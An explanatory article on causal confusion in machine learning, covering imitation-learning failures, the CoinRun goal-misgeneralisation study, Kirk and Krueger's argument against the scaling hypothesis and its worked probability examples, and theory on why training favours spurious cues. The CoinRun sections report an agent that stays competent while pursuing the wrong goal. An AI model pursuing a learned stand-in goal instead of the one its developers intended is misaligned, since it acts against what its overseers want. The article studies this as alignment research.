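# Causal confusion as a source of capability failures in large pretrained models

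## What causal confusion is and what it is meant to explain

Causal confusion occurs when a machine-learning model relies on features that correlate with an outcome but do not cause it, in a setting where only the real causes would remain reliable. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which a neural network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera images show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it matches the recordings closely but drives badly on the road. An identical network with the dashboard masked out drives well despite having less information, because it has to predict braking from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

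Suppose a stop lasts three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second. In the first frame the driver starts to brake and the light is still off. In the next 29 frames the light is on and the driver is still braking. A network that brakes exactly when it sees the light is wrong on one frame at the start of the stop and one at the end, and right on every frame between. When the network drives the car, only the error at the start matters. The light won't come on until the car brakes, and the network won't brake until the light is on, so the car never brakes.

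The light and the braking correlate, meaning that they tend to occur together. What links them is the moment before: the driver had already pressed the pedal, which lit the bulb, and a tenth of a second later was still pressing it. A variable that influences two others in this way, and so makes them correlate without either causing the other, is a confounder. (Usage wobbles here. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls the light itself the confounding variable. De Haan and colleagues call the light a nuisance variable and keep "confounder" for the previous state and action, which is the stricter sense.)

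The network needed to learn what the driver responds to, but a recording shows only what occurred together. Statisticians write P(braking | light on) for how often the driver brakes in frames where the light is on, and in the recordings this is close to 1. They write P(braking | do(light on)) for how often the driver would brake if someone wired the bulb to a switch and turned it on. Turning on the light this way is an intervention, meaning that its value is set from outside, and it would not change how often the driver brakes.

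The usual training method does not close this gap. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means adjusting a model *f* to make its average error on a dataset, (1/n) Σ loss(*f*(xᵢ), yᵢ), as small as possible. This average does not depend on why a prediction was right. Using ERM to copy an expert is called behaviour cloning. The training here is also passive, or offline, because the network learns from a fixed record that its own actions did not shape. It therefore never meets a frame that resulted from its own failure to brake. On the road, its choices affect what the camera records next, and the data become out of distribution, meaning that they come from conditions statistically different from those of training. In many applications such a shift has an outside cause, such as a move to a new hospital or country, but here it results from letting the network drive.

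### When a non-causal feature does no harm

The brake light is still a good predictor of braking. A program that only had to label each frame of the recordings by whether the driver's foot was on the brake should use the light.

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tide height and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Raising the tide would not brighten the night, but a tide gauge can still give a rough indication of moonlight because the moon's effect on both is stable.

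If test data come from the same distribution as training data, a model minimizes its average error by using every informative feature, regardless of causal direction. In one of de Haan and colleagues' experiments, on the video game Pong, the network with the misleading information had lower error on held-out recordings than the network without it, but played worse.

A good score under training conditions is no evidence against causal confusion. Robert Kirk and David Krueger (2022) observe in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* that it can often be demonstrated only out of distribution, because the associations the model learned still hold until then. This also means that nobody can tell from the training data alone whether a feature is misleading, since that depends on where the model is deployed and what people use it for.

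### Three faults under one name

Researchers define causal confusion in different ways. De Haan and colleagues, who also call it causal misidentification, use the term when a cloned policy fails because it mistakes the causes of the expert's actions. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, use it for a model learning to depend on spurious correlations, even if this has not yet caused harm. Kirk and Krueger use it when a model is mistaken about which parts of its environment cause which. These definitions combine three faults that should be distinguished: relying on a non-causal feature to make a prediction, mistaking an association for the effect of an action, and stating false causal claims.

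Someone who knows that the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night can use a tide gauge to guess how bright the night will be. That person relies on a non-causal feature without being confused about causes. The driving network also relies on a non-causal feature, but it has no beliefs about what causes what, and because it outputs only a pedal position, nobody can ask it what brake lights do.

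Taking an association for an effect is what the reader of the gauge would do by proposing to flood the harbour for more moonlight. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, call this "rung collapse", after the ladder on which the computer scientist Judea Pearl placed association below intervention: the question asks for P(Y | do(X)) and the model answers with P(Y | X). On 1,360 test scenarios they found it in between 0.9% and 17.3% of answers from six language models, the newest of them GPT-5.2. The two quantities sometimes agree, so a model can also reach the right answer from a wrong causal picture, which Chang and Geng call "spurious success". Training that rewards only right answers then strengthens the wrong picture. (They use the initials ERM for their own method, which has nothing to do with empirical risk minimisation.)

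False causal claims are the fault most visible in conversation. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some models find causes where there are none, possibly because writers mark causal links with words like "therefore" but seldom describe events that are unconnected. Qwen models often make the opposite error, responding that there is too little information to infer a cause when the text they were given supplies enough.

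A wrong answer to a causal question is weak evidence about what a model has learned. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave eight small and medium-sized language models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) 80 questions set in worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. In every model, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) recovered the answer supported by the stipulated facts at least 96.9% of the time. The information was therefore present in the activations. However, pushing one model's activations along the direction the probe had found did not reliably change its answers, so there is no evidence that this direction alone controls the output.

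A model's correct answers to causal questions are weak evidence of how it will act. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. In one part of the benchmark, models gather data and answer causal questions set by the examiners. In the other, a model faces a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The model has about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find and repair the cause, and the examiners built each system so that a fix chosen from correlations would usually fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at the questions, scoring 79% to 90% on the main set depending on the set-up, but it produced an acceptable diagnosis and repair in fewer than 4% of systems. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% to 77% on the questions but had the highest success rate on repairs, at 43%.

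The strongest models often tested the right controls but missed the working dose or the necessary combination, which is a failure of search. Models that did run a working fix almost always recommended it. The failed repairs should therefore not be read as cases of causal confusion. The comparison does show that a model can be good at answering causal questions but bad at acting on a causal system, or the reverse.

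### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

A model can fail under new conditions in two ways. In capabilities misgeneralisation, it loses its competence and may get stuck, crash or produce nonsense. In goal misgeneralisation, it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction and illustrates it with a video game called CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to dodge enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored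 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Running right and fetching the coin earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward could not distinguish between them. When the end wall was made permeable to test what the agent had learned, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". Yet the part of the agent that estimates how promising a situation is gave the highest values to standing at the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates value had learned different stand-ins for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same record of play.

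Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. For a path τ that the agent takes, let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path if something with a goal produced it, averaged over possible goals, and let p_dev(τ) be its probability if a mechanism without a goal produced it. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it went to the place where its goal used to be. It gave 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, and add that the distinction is hard to draw for models trained on labelled examples, because these models have no separate reward.

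Causal confusion can make an agent fail at its task, like the car that never brakes, or leave it capable but pursuing the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti note that earlier work on causal confusion looked mostly at complete breakdowns, and they cite CoinRun as an example of the other outcome. Langosco and colleagues think the wrong goal is more dangerous, because a capable agent can do a lot to achieve a bad goal, whereas incompetence causes only accidents. With large pretrained models, however, the first concern is loss of competence, which Kirk and Krueger put first in their list of consequences.

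Causal confusion can arise in active as well as passive training. The CoinRun agent learned by playing the game, so its own moves shaped its experience, but none of them could change the coin's position. Only the designers could do that. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Language-model agents can have the same problem. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning that come to associate a tool with incidental cues and call it when those cues appear.

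### From imitation learning to pretraining

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine gave causal confusion its name in 2019, in work on imitation learning, where a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Several groups working on self-driving cars had already found that giving a network the car's recent history made it drive worse, but had not attributed this to confusion about causes. Some writers call it the "latching problem", because the imitator latches on to its own previous action. The term "causal confusion" then spread to neighbouring fields. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes work on models that learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of robot movements and became confused about the reward in three tasks, even after many comparisons.

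In 2022, Kirk and Krueger applied the idea to large pretrained models in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. (Krueger also co-wrote the CoinRun study.) Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word of an enormous fixed body of text. This is passive training by ERM, and one can see it as a kind of imitation learning with human writers as the experts. They claim that a model trained this way will rely on associations that depend on causes it cannot observe, and that more data of the same kind will not fix this. They also claim that its competence will fail when people use it to advise and to act, because conditions will differ from those of training.

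The post challenged the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models, more data and more computing power, with only light further training, would be enough for general competence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists it among the arguments that scale alone will not remove some of the most serious limits of language models. The post itself is more tentative. It treats causal confusion as one possible reason for failure out of distribution, and leaves open whether existing models were confused, whether size helped, and whether later fine-tuning would correct the problem. It is bolder in predicting that a model that lost its confusion during fine-tuning would probably show a sudden leap in competence. Replying to a comment headed *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, one of the post's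 two authors called confusion a spectrum and said that scaled-up passive training "plausibly" leaves a model confused about a lot of how the world works.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical argument can show that under stated conditions, such as a cause missing from the data, ERM will not find the right answer however many examples it is given. It cannot show how often real training data meet those conditions. In experiments that plant a misleading cue, the experimenter knows the true cause and changes only the cue, so they can confidently attribute the failure to the cue. These experiments do not measure how common such cues are in ordinary text.

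Comparisons of small and large models bear directly on the claim about scale, but they are easy to misread. A larger model may do better because it has identified the real cause, or because its larger dataset happened to include the test conditions. In the second case, the improvement is not evidence that the model has identified the cause.

Outsiders mostly cannot inspect the training data of the models now in use, so the best test is often a minimal pair, meaning two questions that differ in one relevant fact. If the answer should change but doesn't, the model is not responding to that fact. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *The Model Says Walk* because a right answer to a single question may come from a cautious habit. They make claims only about behaviour, not about the computation behind it.

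Researchers can best judge how much of a model's brittleness causal confusion explains by removing the model's reliance on the misleading cue, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether performance recovers. If it does, causal confusion was causing the failures. If the model stops using the cue and still fails, something else was wrong, perhaps that the model never learned the skill.

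## Theory: when the real cause is missing from the data

Kirk and Krueger's argument rests on four premises. First, developers train large models by ERM on a varied but fixed body of data. Second, the data leave out some causes of what they record. Third, the data have no environment labels, which would identify the source or set of conditions each example came from. Fourth, people use the trained model to give advice and take actions, which creates situations unlike those in the data.

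Kirk and Krueger use a small example to argue that a varied dataset would not make up for the missing causes and labels, even if it included some data from every kind of situation.

### Shorts, sun and ice cream

People in a town tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny. A model's data record whether each person wore shorts (X) and bought ice cream (Y) each day, but not the weather (Z). Kirk and Krueger put the chance that someone in shorts buys ice cream at 90% on sunny days and 25% on other days. The calculation here adds the assumption that shorts have no effect on appetite, so the same figures hold for people in trousers. It also assumes that people have a 90% chance of wearing shorts on sunny days and a 10% chance on other days, and that half the days are sunny.

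When the model sees someone in shorts, the chance that the day is sunny is 0.9. When it sees someone in trousers, the chance is 0.1. With unlimited data, ERM therefore arrives at:

P(Y | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.835

P(Y | X=0) = 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.315

Now suppose the mayor makes everyone wear shorts. Clothes no longer carry information about the weather, and half the days are still sunny, so P(Y | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575. Making everyone wear trousers gives the same figure, so the choice of clothes has no effect on ice cream sales, even though the prediction is 52 percentage points higher after seeing shorts than after seeing trousers when people dress for the weather.

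In a second town, only 10% of days are sunny. People there choose their clothes in the same way, but dull days are so common that half of the people seen in shorts are wearing them on a dull day, and P(Y | X=1) falls to 0.575. A model trained on data from the first town still predicts 0.835.

| Chance of buying ice cream | Half the days sunny | A tenth of the days sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seen in shorts | 0.835 | 0.575 |
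| Someone seen in trousers | 0.315 | 0.258 |
| Someone made to wear either | 0.575 | 0.315 |

(It is a coincidence of these numbers that 0.575 and 0.315 each appear twice.)

Adding data from the second town does not solve the problem. If the two towns contribute equal numbers of records, the pooled P(Y | X=1) is 0.766, which is wrong for both towns. Collecting more records in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.766 more precise. If each record were labeled with its town, the model could learn a separate probability for each town.

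The formula in Kirk and Krueger's post weights the two chances by P(Z), the share of all days that are sunny, when it should weight them by P(Z | X), the share among days when people wear shorts. With half the days sunny, their formula gives 0.575, which is the correct figure for when people are made to wear shorts. Their main point still holds, because P(Z | X) also depends on the climate. But for predictions to hold in a new place, it has to match the training locations in how people dress as well as in how often the sun shines. The post requires only that it be as sunny as the average training location. If people in an equally sunny town chose their clothes by tossing a coin, wearing shorts would be unrelated to the weather, and the correct figure would again be 0.575.

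### The remark behind the example

Kirk and Krueger say that they adapted this step loosely from "Remark 1" of a paper that Krueger had written with others. In that paper, Krueger and colleagues (2020), *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a training method called REx for data that do have environment labels. Write R₁ to Rₘ for a model's average error in each of m environments. The simpler version of REx minimises

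R₁ + … + Rₘ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

With β at zero, this is ERM. A large β pushes the model to do equally well in every environment, even if it does worse in its best ones. Krueger and colleagues prove that a model must be predicting Y from its real causes if its error is exactly equal across every possible intervention on the inputs and as low as that equality allows. The proof assumes that all the causes of Y are among the inputs and that Y is equally hard to predict whatever the inputs are.

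They add that ERM has no such guarantee even with data from all of those environments, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each one. Their example uses images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green, which a model must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Green digits are labelled high 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, whereas a model that read every shape correctly would match the label only 75% of the time. If almost all the data come from these two environments, ERM will learn to use colour, whatever the rest contains. When Krueger and colleagues used ERM to train a model on these two environments alone, it classified 87.4% of training images correctly but only 17.1% of test images, where green digits were labelled high 10% of the time.

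In the digit example, the data include the real cause, the digit's shape, although the model uses colour anyway. In the shorts example, the real cause is the sun, which is missing from the data. The REx theorem assumes that the causes are observed, so it offers no guarantee for the shorts example. In both examples, ERM without environment labels learns an average over environments, with weights that depend on how someone happened to collect the data.

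Kirk and Krueger conclude that without environment labels ERM "can never learn a non-causally confused model". Adding labels would not be enough to prevent this confusion. For someone in shorts, a model given the town label will correctly predict 0.835 in one town and 0.575 in the other. In each town it will also predict less ice cream for someone in trousers, and anyone who reads that difference as the effect of shorts will be wrong in both.

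### Missing information and causal confusion

A more basic objection to the calculation is that even a forecaster who knows exactly how the town works could make the same error. This forecaster knows that the sun makes people wear shorts and buy ice cream, and that wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream. But the forecaster works in a room without windows and sees only what people are wearing. When someone appears in shorts, the forecaster also predicts 0.835, because shorts are good evidence of sun. If the forecaster is moved to the cloudier town without being told, the prediction stays at 0.835 and is just as wrong as the model's.

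The prediction fails because the forecaster lacks information about the weather, and knowing what causes what does not supply it. The forecaster is not confused about causes, so causal confusion cannot explain the failure.

Ignoring shorts because they cause nothing would not help either, since it would make predictions in the cloudier town worse. A model that ignored shorts would predict the first town's overall purchase rate, 0.575, for everyone. Counting a purchase as 1 and no purchase as 0, its mean squared error in the cloudier town would be 0.283. The model that relies on shorts would have an error of 0.216 there, close to 0.201, the lowest possible from clothes alone.

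*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a simulation that shows when this advantage disappears. The outcome is y = ax + s **b**·**r** + noise, where x is the causal feature, **r** is a set of non-causal features and s is the strength and direction of their link to y. In training, s is 1. If s is still 1 at test time, a regression on all the features predicts better than one on x alone. If s flips to −1, the regression on x alone predicts better. The value of s at which the two have equal error can be calculated when the features are independent with mean zero and the noise has variance 1. Let v be the variance that **b**·**r** contributes in training. With plenty of data, the expected squared error is 1 + (s − 1)²v with all the features and 1 + s²v with x alone, so the full regression has lower error whenever s is above one half, meaning the link keeps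 more than half its training strength.

Relying on shorts to predict the weather causes errors when something else determines what people wear. Kirk and Krueger mention someone who has run out of trousers or is about to exercise. If everyone in the first town chose clothes by tossing a coin, the model would be off by 0.26 for every person, while a constant prediction of 0.575 would be exactly right. The coin affects prediction in the same way as the mayor did. The forecaster in the windowless room would make the same error as the model at first, but on hearing about the coin would know to stop using shorts as evidence, which the model's training doesn't teach it to do.

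The difference matters most when someone has to choose an action. Suppose an ice-cream seller is considering giving away free shorts. A model that treats the association as causal predicts that sales per person will rise from 0.315 to 0.835. The forecaster correctly predicts no change in either town. In the cloudier town, the forecaster still overestimates sales per person, predicting 0.575 instead of 0.315, but the seller only needs to know whether the giveaway would change sales.

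Kirk and Krueger accept part of this. They write that the correct causal model "might not make very good predictions" but would be a more reliable guide to whether getting someone into shorts would work. Krueger and colleagues had similarly noted two years earlier that a model can sometimes use non-causal relationships to predict well across environments, but that choosing interventions requires a causal model.

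The premise about decisions therefore carries most of the argument. If a model makes worse predictions in a new hospital or country, this may only show that it could not see what had changed. The loss of accuracy becomes evidence of confusion if a better-informed reader of the same inputs would have acted differently. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a later post that cites Kirk and Krueger, relies on this premise too. It argues that a model trained on a static dataset learns P(X | Y), while a model that interacts with people needs P(X | do(A)), the consequences of its own action A. The post does not treat this as a limit on scaling. It suggests that laboratories should scale something else, namely the prediction of what happens during live interactions. (Kirk and Krueger also mention language models that treat their own earlier mistakes as evidence about the writer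 they are imitating.)

### Why more records cannot settle the question

A model trained only on records of shorts and ice cream cannot distinguish the town described above from one where the weather has no influence and wearing shorts itself raises the chance of buying ice cream from 0.315 to 0.835, because both towns produce identical records. This problem affects every method of learning from those records, not just ERM.

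The records do limit how large or small the effect of shorts on buying ice cream can be. People wore shorts and bought ice cream in 41.75% of cases. In another 50% of cases they wore trousers, and we don't know whether those people would have bought ice cream in shorts. P(Y | do(X=1)) could therefore be anything from 0.4175, if none of them would have, to 0.9175, if all of them would have. The same reasoning puts P(Y | do(X=0)) between 0.1575 and 0.6575. The effect of shorts could therefore be anything from −0.24 to +0.76, and a longer record would not narrow this range. Kirk and Krueger guess that the real effect is weak and perhaps negative, since someone in shorts is already cooler, but they base this on knowledge about bodies and heat that is not in the records.

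They also express the premise about missing causes in terms of training loss, the error that ERM minimises. They write that zero loss could imply a perfect causal model, but that a model that cannot observe everything will never reach it. However, training loss is a poor measure of causal confusion. If people wore shorts and bought ice cream on every sunny day and on no others, a model could predict ice cream sales from shorts with zero loss, but the seller's free shorts would still not increase sales. A model can also have loss above zero without being confused. For example, it cannot predict the next dice roll from a record of past rolls, but there is no hidden common cause to confuse it.

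### Replies to the argument

Under the post, several readers argued that a large language model is better off than a model that sees only shorts and ice cream.

One commenter pointed out that the training text is full of statements about causes, both general (correlation is not causation) and specific (the moon causes tides), and that a model must learn some of this to predict the text. The commenter added that most of their own ability to make causal inferences came from reading, not from running experiments. One author replied that models would probably learn to imitate how people talk about causality, and that it was "highly plausible" but not certain that they would learn to do so robustly. The author was much more sceptical that this knowledge would govern a model's internal reasoning, but still found the idea plausible.

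The reply is a strong objection to the shorts example. A model can learn from a single sentence that people buy ice cream because it is hot, which it could not learn from any number of records of shorts and ice cream. It then has the forecaster's understanding of the town and can answer the seller correctly. But it still doesn't know whether today is sunny, so its predictions will still suffer in a new climate. Such sentences also help only where people have already worked out the cause and written it down, and only if the model uses what it has read when it acts. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that training on records can teach general strategies for identifying and using causes, which is some evidence that it can teach more than isolated facts.

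The same commenter noted that GPT-3 could solve mathematical word problems and asked why causal reasoning should be different. One difference is that a word problem normally contains all the facts needed to solve it, while the records of shorts and ice cream lack the facts needed to find the effect of shorts, however well a model reasons.

#### Inferring the hidden cause

Another commenter objected that a deep network can infer an unobserved variable. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream tend to occur together, the network may learn to represent something that behaves like sunshine. One author replied that a network can form such hypotheses, but that identifying the correct ones requires environment labels or data from interventions. The commenter had cited Gregor Mendel, who discovered hereditary factors he could not see or alter. The author answered that Mendel needed to intervene to find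 them, and did so by choosing which pea plants to cross.

The commenter is right about prediction if the hidden cause has enough observable effects. Suppose people use sunscreen with probability 0.9 on sunny days and 0.1 on other days, independently of what they wear. For someone with both shorts and sunscreen, a model trained in the first town predicts 0.892, while the correct figure in the cloudier town is 0.835. The error is 0.057, compared with 0.26 when shorts were the model's only input. For someone in shorts without sunscreen, the error is still 0.26, because the shorts suggest sun and the lack of sunscreen suggests the opposite. As a model gets more independent clues, such cases become rare, and the share of sunny days in the training data has less effect on its predictions.

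Extra clues also reduce the confusion about shorts. If a model can tell almost exactly when it is sunny, knowing about shorts adds almost nothing to its prediction. Such clues may be common in ordinary text, where a paragraph about a day at the beach is likely to mention the weather in several ways. They are less likely when the writer did not know about the cause or had reason to hide it.

Observing shorts, sunscreen and ice cream together does not prove the causal structure behind them. One of them might cause the other two, and a model trained only on observational data would need further assumptions to rule this out.

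#### Compression

A third reply was that larger models compress their data better, and that the true causal structure gives the most compact description. On this view, a direct path from shorts to ice cream is a shallow pattern that a model will eventually discard because keeping it makes the description less compact. Kirk and Krueger had earlier suggested, similarly, that beyond some level of complexity a good causal model might be the easiest way to explain the data. They called this speculative but did not dismiss it.

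The reply is wrong for the original example. Describing how often shorts and ice cream occur, separately and together, takes three numbers: P(X), P(Y | X=1) and P(Y | X=0). Describing the same records with a hidden sun takes five: P(Z) and the probabilities of shorts and of ice cream in each kind of weather. Compression therefore favours the account without the sun.

A description that includes the sun becomes the shorter one when the sun has enough visible effects. A full table for n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, while a description with one hidden cause that accounts for all the links between them needs 2n + 1. With three variables, both need seven numbers. With four, the table needs 15 and the hidden-cause description needs nine. Compression is therefore a reason to expect a model to represent hidden causes with many visible effects, which are also the ones it could infer from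 clues. This argument doesn't establish whether neural networks settle on the most compact description.

Another commenter suggested that a model might learn a simple causal explanation and also keep the other associations, with uncertainty about which of them are real. Like the forecaster, such a model would use shorts as evidence about the weather without treating them as a cause of ice cream sales. A model could reach low training loss this way, but it could also do so by learning only the associations, which would predict the same records equally well.

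#### Context as an environment label

Kirk and Krueger assume that a model has no environment labels. One commenter asked what these labels would be for a language model, and suggested a text's web address or, for code, the memory limits of the machine it was written for. But a language model is trained on long stretches of text from a single source rather than on isolated examples, and the earlier part of a document often makes clear what kind of source it is.

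*Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a training method. When the model predicts the answer for an input xᵢ, it also sees earlier inputs x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ from the same environment, without their answers. This is still ERM, but on a longer input. In the shorts example, the earlier inputs would be what other people in the town wore on other days. Half of them wore shorts in the sunnier town, and 18% did in the cloudier one. A model trained on many towns, with each sequence taken from just one, could infer the climate from that share and lower its prediction from 0.835 to 0.575. The claim that ERM needs explicit labels is therefore too strong for prediction. The examples still have to be grouped by environment, but in text the boundaries between documents usually provide the grouping.

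Gupta and colleagues prove that the method behaves like ordinary ERM when it has no earlier inputs. They also prove that, as the number of inputs from a training environment grows, the method's error approaches that of a model given the environment label, provided that the inputs reveal the relevant features of the environment. Their guarantee for new environments is more limited. It assumes that each class of inputs follows a Gaussian distribution, and it covers a new environment only if that environment is closer to one of the training environments than to any training environment with its two answers swapped. This excludes complete reversals, which no number of unlabelled inputs could reveal because swapping the answers leaves the inputs unchanged.

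Gupta and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence that context works as a label. On handwritten characters, where each writer is an environment, ERM was right 79.3% of the time on new writers. The new method scored 78.7% with no earlier inputs and 87.8% with 100 of them. When trained on sequences that mixed writers, it reached only 80.9%, so most of the gain came from having one writer at a time. On images of tissue from different hospitals, ERM scored 68.6% and the new method scored 90.8% with 100 earlier inputs. But the new method scored 92.0% with no earlier inputs, and training it on sequences that mixed hospitals made no difference to its score with 100, so the improvement over ERM did not come from the context identifying the hospital.

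Context can correct the prediction without removing the confusion. In the cloudier town, a model that has inferred the climate predicts 0.575 for someone in shorts and 0.258 for someone in trousers. Both figures are right, but wearing shorts still doesn't cause the difference between them. Gupta and colleagues warn that such models might "zoom in" on harmful spurious correlations that predict well in particular environments.

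Context can remove the confusion when everything in it shares the missing cause. A model that sees what many other people are wearing on the same day can infer whether the sun is out, so one more person's shorts add no information about the weather. Gupta and colleagues give a similar case with the equation y = αx₁ + βμ₂ + noise, where μ₂ is the average of a second feature, x₂, in the current environment. If x₁ and x₂ are correlated, a regression on those two features gives the wrong value for α, the contribution of x₁. Once the regression also includes the environment's averages, it recovers α exactly.

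### How confident Kirk and Krueger were

Kirk and Krueger thought the problem was likely to stop scaled-up models from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to stop them from understanding those concepts, and less likely still to stop them from becoming highly competent. They considered even the last of these probable enough to take seriously. They also allowed that models with these flaws might be powerful and widely used. In the comments, one of them added that a system worth calling artificial general intelligence would almost by definition not be causally confused. Their claim was that static training alone might not produce such a system.

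They listed four open questions on which the argument depends. The first three were whether the training data would contain spurious correlations, whether the model would learn them during pretraining, and whether a deployed model would change its surroundings too suddenly for continual training on new data to keep up. They expected the answer to all three to be yes, probably to an extent that made fine-tuning essential. They considered the fourth question, whether fine-tuning could then correct what the model had learned in pretraining, the most important and the most uncertain.

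The post opens with an example from the image generator DALL-E 2. Asked for "a green stop sign in a field of red flowers", it drew a red sign in eight pictures out of ten. Kirk and Krueger wrote that causal confusion and spurious correlations "may be among the culprits", since stop signs in the training images are almost always red. A commenter instead pointed to the training of CLIP, the component that learns to match captions with images. In training, CLIP almost always compares captions and images that are very different, so it gets little practice at telling a green sign among red flowers from a red sign among green ones. The commenter expected that training on more similar pairs would fix the problem. The pictures fit both explanations, but they do not illustrate the argument about missing causes, because the request stated the colour of the sign.

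## Theory: why training can favour the wrong feature when the right one is visible

A model can learn to rely on a misleading cue, a feature that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere, even when its input includes the real cause and that cause predicts the answer perfectly. In the shorts example, even the best possible predictor used shorts, because the records left out the sun. When the input includes a perfectly predictive cause, the best predictor can ignore the cue without losing accuracy. If a trained model still uses the cue, the reason must be how training leads to one solution rather than another.

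Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for that reason in the easiest tasks they could construct. They studied linear classifiers, which predict from the sign of a weighted sum of the features, and set five conditions. The causal features determine the label without error, and their distribution is the same in training and in use. Among examples with the same label, the cue is unrelated to the causal features. The cue takes only two values in training and reaches the model as a separate input. The paper calls the reliable features "invariant" rather than causal, and its proofs need only that these features stay reliable. The coloured digits in Krueger's earlier paper break the first condition, because shape did not always match the label and colour added real information.

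### A causal feature and a cue

Suppose labels are +1 or −1, the causal feature always equals the label, and the cue equals it 95% of the time. We train a logistic regression on both features, starting with both weights at zero. The first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average of feature times label, which is 1 for the causal feature and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the cue. After one step, the cue's weight is therefore 90% of the causal feature's weight.

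From then on, each example affects the weights less as its score (the total multiplied by the correct label) rises. Scores rise fastest in the majority of examples, where the two features agree. The counterexamples, where the cue indicates the wrong label, keep lower scores, so each one affects the weights more. The cue's weight stops growing when the counterexamples together lower it as much as the majority raise it.

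Nagarajan and colleagues solve this case exactly for very small steps and the exponential loss, exp(−score), which behaves much like the logistic one. If p is the share of examples in which the cue is right, then after training time t the weights are:

causal feature: ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

cue: ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

With p = 0.95, this gives:

| Training time | Weight on causal feature | Weight on cue | Cue's weight relative to causal feature's |
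|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The weight on the cue rises to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 here, and stays there. The causal feature's weight keeps growing, so the cue's relative weight falls. This growth is slow because each increase in score shrinks the next gradient. Squaring the training time roughly halves the cue's relative weight.

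This classifier makes no mistakes even when the cue is reversed, because the causal feature always has the larger weight. Reversing the cue only reduces the margin. At time 100, a reversed cue would have to be 2.7 times its training size to change a prediction.

### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call this mechanism statistical skew. They prove that it occurs in any task that meets their five conditions, including tasks with many causal features, if those features are distributed identically in the majority and the counterexamples. The cue's contribution to the total, relative to the causal features' contribution, then shrinks only as 1/ln t, and more slowly the more often the cue is right in training.

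To isolate the effect in neural networks, they took 30,000 images of handwritten digits and made two copies of each, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then built a second dataset by duplicating the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Both datasets contained the same distinct images, so only the frequencies differed. The network trained on the unbalanced set was less robust when the cue changed. A similar experiment with photographs of ten kinds of object gave the same result, but even the network trained on the balanced set was not completely robust, so the imbalance was not the only cause.

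### Geometric skew

With unlimited training, a linear classifier of this kind approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. Size here is measured by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the two-feature case, the causal weight plus the cue weight must be at least 1 for the majority examples, and the causal weight minus the cue weight must be at least 1 for the counterexamples. The smallest weights that meet both constraints are 1 for the causal feature and 0 for the cue. A single counterexample is enough to produce this solution, whereas without any, both weights would be ½.

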